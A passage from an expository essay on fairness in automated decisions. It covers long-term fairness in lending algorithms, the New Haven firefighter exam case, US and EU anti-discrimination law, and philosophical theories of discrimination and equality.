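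A small example shows how the ban can make it impossible. Two groups of equal size apply for loans in two rounds. Half of group 0 starts with a score of 700 and half with 650. In group 1, half starts with 650 and half with 600. Borrowers with a score of at least 650 always repay and gain 50 points, while borrowers below 650 always default and lose 100. People who don't get a loan keep the same score.

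| Policy in both rounds | Group 0's average | Group 1's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loans (same as at the start) | 675 | 625 | 50 |
| Lend to everyone with at least 650 | 775 | 675 | 100 |
| Lend only to people with exactly 650 | 700 | 650 | 50 |
| Lend only to people in group 1 with at least 650 | 675 | 675 | 0 |

No policy that ignores the group can bring the gap below 50 points. The people who start at 650 fare equally well in both groups, because the bank can't treat them differently. The others in group 0 start at 700 and can only rise, and the others in group 1 start at 600 and can only fall. Lending to everyone who will repay, which is the usual rule, doubles the gap.

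The policy that closes the gap uses group membership directly. It refuses everyone in group 0, including people who would repay, and leaves group 1 with the same average as under the usual rule. This is levelling down, as in the school with plenty of tutors. The comparison changes if the bank can fund only a quarter of all applicants in each round. Lending to the people in group 0 who start at 700 gives averages of 725 in group 0 and 625 in group 1, while lending to those in group 1 who start at 650 gives 675 in both groups. Both choices add the same total number of points.

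The result also depends on who can repay. If people with 600 points repaid their loans too, the bank could lend to everyone with 600 in the first round and everyone with 650 in the second. All applicants would then finish with 700 without the bank looking at anyone's group. The ban therefore blocks long-term fairness when loans mainly help people who are already ahead, but not necessarily when they also help people who are behind.

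Hu and colleagues look for a compromise. They train a neural network to simulate how borrowers' characteristics change, then train a policy on the simulated borrowers. The training minimises a weighted sum of the gap in the final round, the policy's prediction errors and the direct effect of the group on decisions in each round. They measure the direct effect by changing the group given to the policy while keeping everything else about the borrower the same.

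They tested the policy on 10,000 artificial borrowers over ten rounds, and on Taiwanese credit records to which they added invented later rounds. The policy had a smaller final gap and a smaller direct effect than models trained under ordinary fairness constraints, but it predicted less accurately. The two kinds of fairness were therefore partly compatible in these data. However, the same neural network generated the borrowers for training and testing, so the test would not have revealed mistakes in how the network imitated borrowers.

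### Equal gains

In *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, Lear and Zhang compare how much people's qualifications improve. They choose a function g(x, x′) that gives a person's gain in moving from state x to state x′. Gains must add up, so moving from 650 to 750 in two steps counts the same as doing it in one. The expected gain under policy π for group s is

V(π, s) = E[ g(x₁, x₂) + g(x₂, x₃) + … ]

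after two interventions, which make the bank use π in every round and set the person's group to s. The policy satisfies qualification gain parity if

C(π) = V(π, 0) − V(π, 1) = 0.

In the two-round example, the usual rule adds 100 points to group 0's average and 50 to group 1's, so C is 50.

To learn a policy with a small C, Lear and Zhang add a penalty to proximal policy optimization, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Each step increases

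expected advantage − β₁ × (change from the previous policy) − β₂ × C²

where the advantage is how much more an action earns the bank than the policy's average action in the same state. Because C is squared, a gap of 20 points costs four times as much as a gap of 10. As with other penalties, the bank may still accept a gap if it is profitable enough.

Whether a policy has equal gains depends heavily on the choice of g. Lear and Zhang think progress is harder near the top, so in their experiments the gain is proportional to the difference between the cubes of the two score levels. Moving from level 1 to level 2 then counts as 2³ − 1³ = 7, while moving from level 5 to level 6 counts as 6³ − 5³ = 91, thirteen times as much. A policy can therefore have equal gains even though far more people advance in one group than in the other.

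Equal gains also preserve any starting gap. If both groups in the example gained 50 points, group 0 would still be 50 points ahead. Lear and Zhang therefore offer a second version that adds an imaginary earlier round in which both groups have the same scores. The group's effect on the starting score then counts as part of the gain, and C becomes the whole final gap.

### Direct, delayed and environmental effects

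A loan can raise a borrower's score at once. It can also bring the borrower into a position from which the score would rise further even without another loan. Lear and Zhang separate these effects with two hypothetical policies that no bank would use:

- The baseline policy refuses everyone in every round.
- Under the virtual policy, people move from state to state as they would under the real policy, but each round's gain is calculated as if the bank had refused them in that round.

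The direct effect is the gain under the real policy minus the gain under the virtual one. The delayed effect is the gain under the virtual policy minus the gain under the baseline. The remaining part, the gain under the baseline, comes from the environment alone.

In an example that shows all of these effects, anyone who starts a round with at least 700 points gains an extra 10 points, perhaps because a good score brings cheap credit from other companies. The bank lends to everyone with at least 650 points.

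| | Total gain | Direct | Delayed | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 700 | 120 | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Starts at 650 | 110 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Starts at 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group 0's average | 115 | 100 | 5 | 10 |
| Group 1's average | 55 | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| Difference between groups | 60 | 50 | 0 | 10 |

Lear and Zhang call the differences in the last row the direct policy effect, the indirect policy effect and the spurious policy effect. "Spurious" is a misleading name, because the 10 points of this effect are a real advantage that group 0 gets from its higher starting scores. The bank's policy can't change these points and can only offset them, which would require the other two effects to favour group 1 by 10 points in total.

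The size of the environmental part depends on the baseline. Refusing everyone is also a policy, so it isn't a neutral baseline. If the baseline were lending to everyone, the people who start at 600 would default twice and lose 200 points each. The environmental part would then be 160 points instead of 10, even though the bank and the borrowers are the same.

Lear and Zhang also connect the direct effect to benefit fairness, which gives people who would benefit equally an equal chance of a positive decision. A person's direct effect is the sum over all rounds of the chance of a loan in each state multiplied by the benefit of a loan in that state. If applicants in both groups have the same distribution of benefits in every round, benefit fairness makes the two groups' direct effects equal.

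Otherwise, Lear and Zhang say, benefit fairness is incompatible with removing the difference. This is slightly too strong, since a bank that refuses everyone achieves both, but the two aims do conflict in the example. The usual rule satisfies benefit fairness because it lends to everyone who would gain 50 points and to nobody who would lose 100. Half of group 1 would not gain from a loan, so the direct effect still favours group 0 by 50 points.

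Another penalty, meant to encourage both kinds of fairness, compares every applicant in group 0 with every applicant in group 1. A difference in two applicants' chances of getting a loan counts fully if they would benefit equally from the loan, and less the more their benefits would differ.

The experiments tested the penalties in a lending simulator built by other researchers. A repayment raises a borrower's score by one level and a default lowers it by one. Random drift can also move a score by one level, whatever the bank does. Two settings use repayment rates estimated from Home Credit and Lending Club records, and in both, group 1 starts with lower scores. In a third setting the groups start equal, but group 1's scores are more likely to drift down.

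In all three settings, the policies with penalties had smaller differences in gains than ordinary proximal policy optimization and two rival methods. Lear and Zhang acknowledge that this is unsurprising, because only their policies were trained to reduce that difference. The policy with the first penalty alone earned the bank about as much as its rivals. Adding the penalty for benefit fairness tended to reduce profit, though with Home Credit's repayment rates it also made the gains more equal.

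During training, the direct effect changed much more than the delayed effect. A heavier penalty for benefit fairness reduced the direct effect further. With Lending Club's repayment rates, raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 2 brought the groups' loan rates closer together.

### Testing whether the environment treats the groups alike

The environment in the two-round example gives group 0 an advantage, but it treats people with the same score and loan identically. Deng and colleagues would call this environment fair. Their criterion in *What Hides behind Unfairness?*, dynamics fairness, requires the sensitive attribute to have no direct effect on the reward or the next state.

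Suppose instead that a credit agency is slow to record repayments from group 1, so that a repaid loan adds only 40 points to their scores. To detect this, the bank compares people with the same score s and the same decision a:

direct effect = Σ { E[ next score | group 0, s, a ] − E[ next score | group 1, s, a ] } · P(s, a | group 1)

Half of group 1 gets a loan in the first round, and each of these borrowers gains 10 points less than a comparable person in group 0. The direct effect is therefore 5 points. The bank can make the same calculation for its rewards.

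The formula requires data on people in both groups with the same scores and decisions. In the example, nobody in group 0 starts with 600 points, so the records don't show how the environment would affect such a person. The bank would have to assume that the pattern at higher scores continues at 600. The formula also assumes that no hidden factor influences both the decision and the result.

Deng and colleagues tried the test in simulated lending environments, 64 for each of the two effects, varying how much each environment favoured one group. They scaled the estimates so that the largest were about 1. In the environments that treated the groups alike, the estimated effects on the reward ranged from −0.08 to 0.01, and those on the next state from −0.06 to 0.12. Strong favouritism was easy to detect, but weak favouritism was not. In one environment that slightly favoured a group, the estimated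 effect on the next state was 0.03, smaller than the 0.12 estimated in one of the fair environments. A bank using the test would therefore need to decide how large an estimate counts as evidence of unfairness.

Their algorithm, InsightFair, uses the test to decide when to treat groups differently:

1. Learn a model of the environment from the data collected so far, and test whether it is fair.
2. If it is fair and the groups' current states are close, consider only plans that treat the groups alike.
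3. Otherwise, also consider plans that treat them differently.
4. Choose the plan with the highest expected return after subtracting a penalty for the expected gap in well-being.

Deng and colleagues compared four methods in a lending environment that favoured one group. InsightFair had the smallest gap in well-being between the groups and a return similar to that of an algorithm with no fairness aim. A version that always treated the groups alike performed worst. In a fair environment where one group started ahead, always treating the groups alike widened the gap between their scores. InsightFair first brought the scores together and then treated the groups alike.

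We can learn little about borrowers' lives from the lending results, however, because Deng and colleagues define well-being as the sum of a group's rewards, and the reward in this environment is the interest the bank earns from the group minus the cost of its defaults. Equal well-being therefore means the bank makes the same profit from both groups. In their other environment, an agency sends resources to sites with problems such as rats. The reward there is closer to people's own interests because it falls with every problem the agency misses. InsightFair considerably reduced the gap in that environment too, with a slightly lower return.

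### Who is responsible for the gap

Deng and colleagues use their criterion to assign responsibility. If the groups start equal and the environment is fair, any later gap must come from the decisions. If the environment is unfair, they see a mathematical justification for compensating the disadvantaged group. But the mathematics shows only that equal well-being requires compensation, not that the bank should provide it rather than the government or the credit agency.

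Causing a gap is also different from doing something wrong, so the size of the gap alone is a poor guide to whether the bank has treated group 1 badly. In the two-round example without the extra 10 points, the groups start 50 points apart and the bank's usual rule adds another 50. The bank causes this increase even though it ignores group membership and the environment is fair. It could have avoided the increase by lending to nobody, but half of group 1 would have lost 100 points each.

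Knowing where a gap comes from seems more useful for deciding who can fix it. If the credit agency records group 1's repayments late, the agency can correct its procedure. The bank could make up for the delay with extra loans to group 1, but it would have to treat the groups differently, and until then group 1's scores at other banks would suffer. If the gap comes from the past, nobody may be left to correct the cause, and whether the bank should help depends on what it owes to people whose disadvantage it did not create.

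### When a more generous lender earns more

A bank may have its own reasons to help borrowers raise their scores. In the first example, lending to someone with a 70% chance of repaying loses the bank money now but raises the borrower's score by 5 points on average. Jabbari and Wang call such borrowers investment candidates. They study a rule that limits the gap between the groups' average scores, and they measure the share of profit the bank loses by following it.

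In a single round, a rule that requires nearly equal averages can cost the bank close to 100% of its profit, even if the two groups have almost the same distribution of scores. Over many rounds, the share of profit lost can fall to zero. The bank lends to everyone whose score it expects to rise, including investment candidates. In both groups, these people eventually reach the maximum score, where the bank earns the most from them, and the early losses become small compared with the later profits.

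The proofs require strong assumptions. In one version, borrowers whose scores the bank expects to rise must almost never default. In another, the bank must make several loans to each person before it updates the score. The chance of repaying must also depend only on the score, not on the group.

People whose scores would fall on average if they borrowed never get loans, so a gap between the groups can remain. The proof that the price reaches zero therefore covers only rules that allow a gap at least as large as these people's average score. This gap can be large. With a maximum score of 850, the usual rule in the two-round example would eventually bring everyone in group 0 to 850 but leave half of group 1 at 600, so the groups' averages would be 125 points apart.

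Jabbari and Wang also simulated a million people over 100 rounds. The investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more in total than three alternatives, one of which maximised each round's profit. The simulation didn't satisfy all the assumptions of the proofs, so investing for the long term may help in more cases than the theorems cover.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask when a fairer policy ends up better for the lender as well. They consider a lender that minimises

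(1 − λ) × its own loss + λ × unfairness

on today's applicants, then evaluate the policy on the population it produces. If fairness means helping the worse-off group without refusing more people in the other, they prove that some weights λ are too small for everyone's good. This happens whenever lending to a break-even applicant from the disadvantaged group makes that person a less costly customer later than a refusal would.

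A break-even loan costs the lender nothing today. The lender gains a better customer if the borrower repays, and can refuse the next application if the borrower defaults. Lowering the cut-off slightly can therefore pay for itself. When fairness means equal results and the lender may also approve fewer people in the better-off group, the policy pays for itself only if the lender gains more from one group than it loses from the other.

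On FICO credit-score data, policies that gave fairness a small weight were worse choices than fairer policies for a lender that counts only the profits and losses on the loans it makes. A lender that also counts refusing people who would have repaid as a loss can gain when borrowers default and their scores collapse. It can then predict more easily who won't repay, so it makes fewer mistakes even though its customers are worse off.

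*Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) offers decision-makers a set of policies with different trade-offs between performance and fairness over time, and tests this approach on hiring and fraud detection. Valdrighi and colleagues' result suggests that decision-makers choosing among such policies should consider how each one will change the population, because a trade-off measured on today's applicants may later disappear.

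### Repayments that nobody sees

A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that equality among approved applicants doesn't guarantee equality among all applicants. One common criterion requires the same approval rate in each group among people who would repay. It is meaningless when measured only on approved applicants, because their approval rate is always 100%.

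The bank can use software to predict how the refused applicants would have behaved, but the predictions may understate the difference in repayment between groups. Suppose people in group 1 are 10 percentage points less likely to repay. The bank refuses half of group 1 and a fifth of group 0, and the software overestimates the refused applicants' chances of repaying by 10 points in both groups. Because the bank refuses more of group 1, the error raises that group's estimated repayment rate by 5 points and group 0's by only 2, so the gap appears to be 7 points.

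Valdrighi and colleagues therefore limit both the estimated gap and the possible error in it. To guarantee a true gap of at most 10 points, for example, they limit each to 5. They estimate the error from people the bank approved under earlier policies, giving more weight to those who resemble the applicants it now refuses. In partly simulated environments, their algorithm was about as fair and performed about as well as an algorithm given everyone's true behaviour.

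To get enough data, the algorithm encourages the bank to approve some applicants it would otherwise refuse. These borrowers are harmed if they default, because their scores fall, but the bank uses what it learns from their loans to treat later applicants more fairly.

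## A discarded promotion test and the reasons for each kind of fairness

A bank that wants to close a gap between two groups often has to treat their members differently. New Haven, Connecticut, faced a similar choice in 2004, after white firefighters did much better on a promotion exam than Black and Hispanic ones. The city threw out the results. In 2009, the US Supreme Court ruled that doing so was racial discrimination.

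### The exam and the vote

In late 2003, 118 firefighters took exams to become lieutenants or captains. A contract with the firefighters' union gave the written part 60% of the total score and the oral part 40%. The city charter let officials fill each vacancy only from the top three candidates on the list. The figures below come from the opinions in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), as published by FindLaw.

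| Exam and group | Took it | Passed | Pass rate | Share of the white pass rate | Eligible for immediate promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant, white | 43 | 25 | 58.1% | | 10 |
| Lieutenant, Black | 19 | 6 | 31.6% | 54% | 0 |
| Lieutenant, Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20.0% | 34% | 0 |
| Captain, white | 25 | 16 | 64.0% | | 7 |
| Captain, Black | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 59% | 0 |
| Captain, Hispanic | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 59% | 2 |

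Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and all four minority pass rates were far below that threshold. But the groups were small. If two more Black candidates had passed the captain's exam, their pass rate would have been 62.5%, almost the same as the white rate. The result also depends on whether one compares pass rates or eligibility for promotion. A quarter of the Hispanic candidates for captain were eligible for immediate promotion, compared with 28% of the white candidates, which meets the 80% standard.

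The city's civil service board held five meetings about the results. Frank Ricci, a firefighter with dyslexia, told the board that he had studied for 8 to 13 hours a day and had paid a neighbour to read the books onto tape. Other firefighters said that some questions didn't fit New Haven's procedures. They also said that many white candidates could get books and advice from relatives in the fire service, while most minority candidates were the first in their families to join. The board split two to two, so the results lapsed and the city promoted nobody. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

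### Why the Court called it discrimination

A lower court found no discrimination, partly because the city had discarded everyone's results. The Supreme Court disagreed, five to four. Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that the city had acted "because the higher scoring candidates were white". An employer may discard results for that reason only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for the exam's effect on minority candidates. The majority held that New Haven had no such basis, because the exam was related to the job and nobody had shown that an equally good exam with less unequal results was available.

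Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, thought the city had good cause to doubt its exam. Nearby Bridgeport had given more weight to the oral part, and minority firefighters held a third of its lieutenant and captain posts. In New Haven, where almost 60% of residents were Black or Hispanic, only one of the 21 fire captains was Black.

The causal criteria for decisions would probably have missed what the majority objected to. They measure how a person's own race affects the decision about that person. If one of the ten white candidates at the top of the lieutenants' list had been Black, with the same score, the pass rates would hardly have changed, and the city would probably still have discarded the results. Its decision could therefore be counterfactually fair to each candidate individually, although the city made it because of the race of the successful candidates as a group. Detecting this would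 require a criterion based on counterfactuals in which the race of many candidates changes at once.

Timing also mattered. Kennedy wrote that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. But once New Haven had seen the results, it could not reweight the scores. Counting the oral part for 70% would have let the city consider three Black candidates for the vacancies, and the majority thought this change might have been illegal. The same weighting could therefore be lawful if chosen before the test but unlawful if adopted in response to the results. A promotion formula can't capture that difference, because it doesn't record when or why somebody chose it.

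The ruling did not end the dispute over the weighting. Michael Briscoe, a Black firefighter, had the best oral score of all 77 candidates for lieutenant but came 24th overall because of his written score. He sued over the 60/40 formula, and in 2011 a federal appeals court allowed his case to proceed.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to treat people worse because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lawyers call this disparate treatment. Disparate impact is the use of a practice that isn't meant to discriminate but hurts one group more than another without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about a company that required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately,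 and neither was significantly related to job performance.

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by Justice Department lawyers, sets out the steps of such a claim:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
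3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice that causes less disparity.

The ban on disparate treatment permits some things that counterfactual fairness forbids, although it looks like the legal counterpart of procedural fairness. If race lowers applicants' scores through worse schooling, an employer who uses a single cut-off isn't treating anyone differently because of race, even though an applicant might have had a different result if they were of another race. The law also forbids some obvious corrections, because the 1991 Act bans employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race. An employer that added eight points to every score in group 1, or ranked applicants within their own group, might satisfy counterfactual fairness and break the law.

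Disparate impact matches outcome fairness even less closely. Disparate impact claims in employment usually concern who gets hired or promoted, which in policy learning is the decision rather than the outcome. A school that tutors everyone has no disparity in who gets tutoring, even if one group still passes the year less often.

The two ideas also concern different causes. Outcome fairness depends on what would happen to a person if their race were different. In an impact claim, the suspected cause is the employer's practice, so it is natural to compare promotion rates with those another practice would produce, without imagining a candidate of another race. The last step of an impact claim resembles a test for Pareto domination, because employers fail it if they could reduce the disparity without compromising their legitimate aims. If every fairer practice would select worse firefighters,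 the city may keep its exam, even if the disparity is large.

### US law since 2023

In 2023 the Supreme Court held that race-conscious admissions at two universities were unconstitutional (HR Dive, 2026). Chief Justice Roberts wrote in the opinion, "Eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it" (FindLaw). Colleges may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, but they may not set separate cut-offs for different races, as the efficient policies in the earlier admissions example do to admit more of group 1.

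The Trump administration has since moved against disparate impact as well. In an executive order of April 2025, it told all agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). In December 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, and the Department of Transportation (2026) did the same in June 2026. The Education Department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). It will now treat a school policy that harms one group more than others as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional.

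Under an April 2026 rule, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau will no longer use disparate impact to enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). The change matters most for credit cards, personal loans and some car loans. Mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and the rule leaves state laws unchanged, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026).

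For employment, the most important document is the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 9, 2026. Under guidelines from 1978, a selection procedure with an adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. The office concluded that these guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions based on race. It would let employers defend any practice that rationally serves a valid business purpose, and it presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are job-related. Workers would have to prove that the practice itself, rather than "external factors", caused the disparity.

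That last requirement is hard to apply. If Black candidates score lower because they had less help with studying, the exam and the unequal help jointly cause the disparity. A different exam might remove the disparity, so in one sense the exam causes it, but an employer could reply that the unequal help is an external factor. Most of the disparities in the earlier examples, from college admissions to credit scores, also have joint causes.

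The opinion uses New Haven to show how impact law puts employers in an impossible position. The city said it feared a lawsuit from minority candidates, but the Supreme Court found that it would have had a good defence, so the law did not require it to discard the exam. The government's lawyers answer in a footnote that employers feel the pressure even when they would win. That is plausible, though clearer rules about which tests are safe might relieve the pressure without weakening liability so much.

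They also go further than the New Haven majority. In their view, even an action that doesn't mention race is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. This seems to cover an employer who gives more weight to oral exams in future because minority candidates do better on them. It might also cover a designer who trains an algorithm to narrow the gap between two races, even if the finished policy doesn't use race as an input. Kennedy's majority opinion left employers some room for such choices at the design stage.

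The Office of Personnel Management, which runs federal hiring, announced that it has already removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. The National Law Review reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's agenda projected that the commission would rescind its part of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Title VII has not changed. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that workers can still bring impact claims themselves, under federal or state law. Courts don't have to accept the government's reading. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) accuses the government's lawyers of ignoring more than fifty years of settled law and what Congress intended in 1991.

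### Direct and indirect discrimination in the European Union

EU law makes a similar distinction. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than another "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation" because of racial or ethnic origin. The words "would be" allow comparison with a hypothetical person, much like a counterfactual. Indirect discrimination means using an apparently neutral rule that puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. A test that is useful but not necessary might therefore fail this standard even if it satisfied the US government's lawyers.

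Direct discrimination can cover people who don't belong to the disadvantaged group. To prevent tampering, an electricity company in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa placed meters about six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, but below two metres elsewhere. A shopkeeper in the district who wasn't Roma complained that she couldn't read hers. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she could bring the claim, and that the practice was direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents. The shopkeeper's meter would have been at the same height whatever her own ethnicity. As in New Haven, the decision-maker responded to the make-up of a group.

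The same court has limited the use of a sensitive attribute, whether to predict costs or to correct results. In 2011, in a case started by the Belgian consumer group Test-Achats, it struck down an exception that let insurers charge men and women different premiums. Since December 2012, insurers in the EU may not do this in new contracts, even to equalise men's and women's welfare. Employers have a little more freedom. In *Marschall* (1997), the court accepted a rule that gives women preference over equally qualified men for posts in which women are underrepresented, provided that the employer considers each man's circumstances. The rule affects only near-ties, where the employer gives up little or nothing by choosing by sex.

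### Can a fair procedure make any result fair?

Courts have to apply these rules whether or not they agree with them. The moral case for a fair procedure often starts with John Rawls, who distinguished three kinds of procedural justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Perfect procedural justice has an independent standard for a fair result and a procedure sure to meet it. For example, people who want equal slices of cake can have whoever cuts it take the last slice. Imperfect procedural justice has a standard but no reliable procedure, as in a criminal trial, which should convict only the guilty but sometimes fails. Pure procedural justice has no independent standard. If people freely make fair bets, whatever distribution results is fair.

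A promotion exam seems to be a case of imperfect procedural justice, because some candidates would be better officers than others. One should then ask whether the exam identifies them, and a limit on the influence of race doesn't measure that. Lotteries are closer to pure procedural justice. If two patients would benefit equally from surgery and the hospital can treat only one, no further standard determines who should get it, and equal odds are fair. This is a good argument for procedural fairness between people with equal claims, but it doesn't support a college that ignores ability because only a lottery is counterfactually fair.

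Rawls adds that a pure procedure makes a result fair only if people actually carry it out. The New Haven firefighters had a related complaint. They had spent months preparing for a promotion test, and the city threw out the results after it saw who had scored best. They could have made the same complaint if the city had thrown out the results to help the mayor's friends, so a criterion about race doesn't cover it.

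Rawls's own principle of fair equality of opportunity comes closer to a limit on outcomes. It requires that people with the same talent and willingness to use it have the same prospects of success, whatever social class they were born into. In causal terms, this is a path-specific limit, because the family's position may affect a person's prospects only through that person's talent and willingness. But the principle applies to society's main institutions over a whole life, and doesn't specify how a single fire department should correct for bad schools.

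### What makes discrimination wrong

Deborah Hellman argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people by treating them as having lower moral worth. Whether an act demeans people depends on its social meaning, which history helps determine, not on the decision-maker's intention.

On this view, treating everyone identically can be wrong. In the 1960s, Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools after courts ordered it to desegregate. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1971 because the city had closed the pools to everyone. A causal test would show no effect of race on who could swim, but by closing the pools the city plainly conveyed that white residents should not have to share water with Black ones. New Haven also took something away from everyone because of race, but its decision is much harder to read as a statement that white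 firefighters are worth less. Hellman's account can therefore give different verdicts on two decisions with the same formal structure, which no rule about probabilities can do.

Benjamin Eidelson's account in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) is about how the decision-maker reasons. He argues that discrimination is wrong in itself when it shows disrespect for people as persons, by failing to give their interests proper weight or to treat them as individuals who shape their own lives. One could accuse New Haven of this because officials counted candidates by race and disregarded their months of study. But if two cities gave every candidate exactly the same chances, one after considering them with respect and the other out of contempt, only the second would wrong its candidates in Eidelson's sense.

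Both accounts give some support to procedural fairness as a precaution. An official who can't see a person's race has fewer opportunities to act on contempt for it. Neither account implies that race must never influence a decision or that results must be equal.

In a 2018 essay on indirect discrimination, Hellman also argues that people have a reason not to compound an earlier injustice, which they do when they use its effects as grounds for disadvantaging the victim again. An insurer does this if it charges a woman more because a violent partner has injured her, even though the injuries raise its costs.

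In the early 1970s, according to Justice Ginsburg, Black and Hispanic people were 30% of New Haven's population but held only 3.6% of its 502 firefighting jobs. If discrimination kept the parents of Black and Hispanic candidates out of the fire service, and candidates without relatives there had less help with the 2003 exam, then ranking by exam score passed some of the old exclusion on to the next generation. The matching criterion is path-specific fairness that rules out any effect of race on the score through family connections.

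The match isn't exact, because the duty concerns people who have suffered from injustice. Some Black candidates may have had plenty of help, and some white candidates may have suffered from other injustices. Hellman also treats the duty as one reason among others. People in burning buildings need competent officers, so a department might justifiably use an exam that compounds an injustice if no other method identifies such officers. A constraint that sets the forbidden effect to zero doesn't allow such exceptions.

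### Luck and priority

Luck egalitarians give the most direct argument for equal outcomes. G. A. Cohen, in "On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice" (1989), holds that egalitarians should try to remove the influence of brute luck on how people fare, while leaving inequalities that come from their own choices. Nobody chooses their race, so race should not make anyone's life worse. This supports limiting the effect of race on outcomes, with an exception for effects that come from free choices.

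But luck egalitarianism also supports much more than outcome fairness. Frank Ricci didn't choose to have dyslexia, so a luck egalitarian has the same reason to care about that as about another candidate's race. Outcome fairness compares only groups that somebody has decided to protect, and its group-level versions ignore how luck is distributed within each group. A school could equalise two groups' pass rates while pupils with illnesses or chaotic homes fail in both.

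Elizabeth Anderson rejects this approach in "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999). She argues that it would abandon people who suffer through their own bad choices and would insult others by compensating them for supposed inferiority. In her view, the aim of equality is a society in which nobody dominates or looks down on anybody else. On that view, it could matter a great deal whether Black residents ever see a Black captain, even if pay and welfare were the same in every group, and a measure of average welfare wouldn't detect this.

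Derek Parfit offers another alternative in *Equality or Priority?*, a 1991 lecture. On the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how that person compares with others. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen builds on a similar idea in *Born Free and Equal?* (2014). He argues that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does, and that harm counts for more when it falls on people who are badly off.

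Giving priority to the worse off supports neither equal decisions nor equal outcomes. In the example of the school with tutors for half its pupils, we can treat each pupil's chance of passing as their welfare. If we add up the square roots of these chances, which gives extra weight to low ones, the best policy tutors 63% of group 0 and 37% of group 1. With logarithms, which favour the worse off more strongly, the shares are 46% and 54%. An equal split is best at only one strength of priority between these two. Equal pass rates require absolute priority for the worst off, as under the max-min rule.

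### The levelling-down objection

Parfit used the priority view to avoid a problem for people who think inequality is bad in itself. They must accept that removing inequality makes the world better in at least one way, even when nobody gains. For example, if some people are blind, they must accept that blinding everyone else would be an improvement in one respect, because it would produce equality. Parfit expected many readers to find that absurd.

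New Haven came close to levelling down when it discarded the test. At least 17 white and 2 Hispanic candidates lost an immediate chance of promotion, and nobody was promoted in their place. The city could answer that a better exam would later have helped people whom this one had disadvantaged. A school that has a tutor for every pupil but leaves half of group 0 without one couldn't give a similar answer.

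Larry Temkin, in *Inequality* (1993), accepts the consequence that Parfit finds absurd. The objection depends on the claim that a situation can't be worse in any respect unless it is worse for someone, which Temkin thinks is false. If wicked people live better than saints, that seems unjust even if a change would benefit nobody. He doesn't recommend blinding anyone, since equality is only one of the things that matter and the loss of sight matters far more. An egalitarian who reasons like this would add a penalty for inequality to the objective, as some of the lending algorithms do, and accept a gap when closing it would sacrifice too much of the other goals.

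Andrew Mason suggested in 2001 that equality might be valuable only when it benefits someone. This idea fits Viviano and Bradic's method, which puts welfare before fairness. Mason's idea avoids levelling down, but it is hard to explain why equality should stop mattering when nobody gains from it.

Other egalitarians object to how an inequality came about. Parfit calls this the deontic view and accepts that the levelling-down objection doesn't affect it, because people who hold it need not think an inequality with innocent causes is bad. They would want to know whether New Haven's unequal results came from past exclusion or from chance. If they came from exclusion, the city might owe something to the people it had excluded, but discarding an exam would be an odd way to compensate them.

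The priority view has its own difficulty, which matters for policies that distribute chances. In "Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Others" (2009), Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve imagine someone who will soon develop either a slight or a severe disability, with equal probability. The person must choose now between a treatment that works only for the slight disability and one that works only for the severe disability, and rationally finds them equally good. Under the priority view, a stranger choosing on the person's behalf should prefer the treatment for the severe disability, even though no one else is affected and the person has no reason to prefer it. Otsuka and Voorhoeve conclude that extra concern for the worse off makes sense mainly when different people's interests compete, as they do when a school has too few tutors.

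## What the cases assume about cause and effect

Philosophers can debate how much race or sex should affect people's lives without measuring how much they do, but a college or bank that adopts a causal criterion has to estimate that effect or at least assume one. It must decide how an applicant would have differed if they had been of another race, although nobody has observed the same applicant with each race.

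### Can anyone change a person's race?

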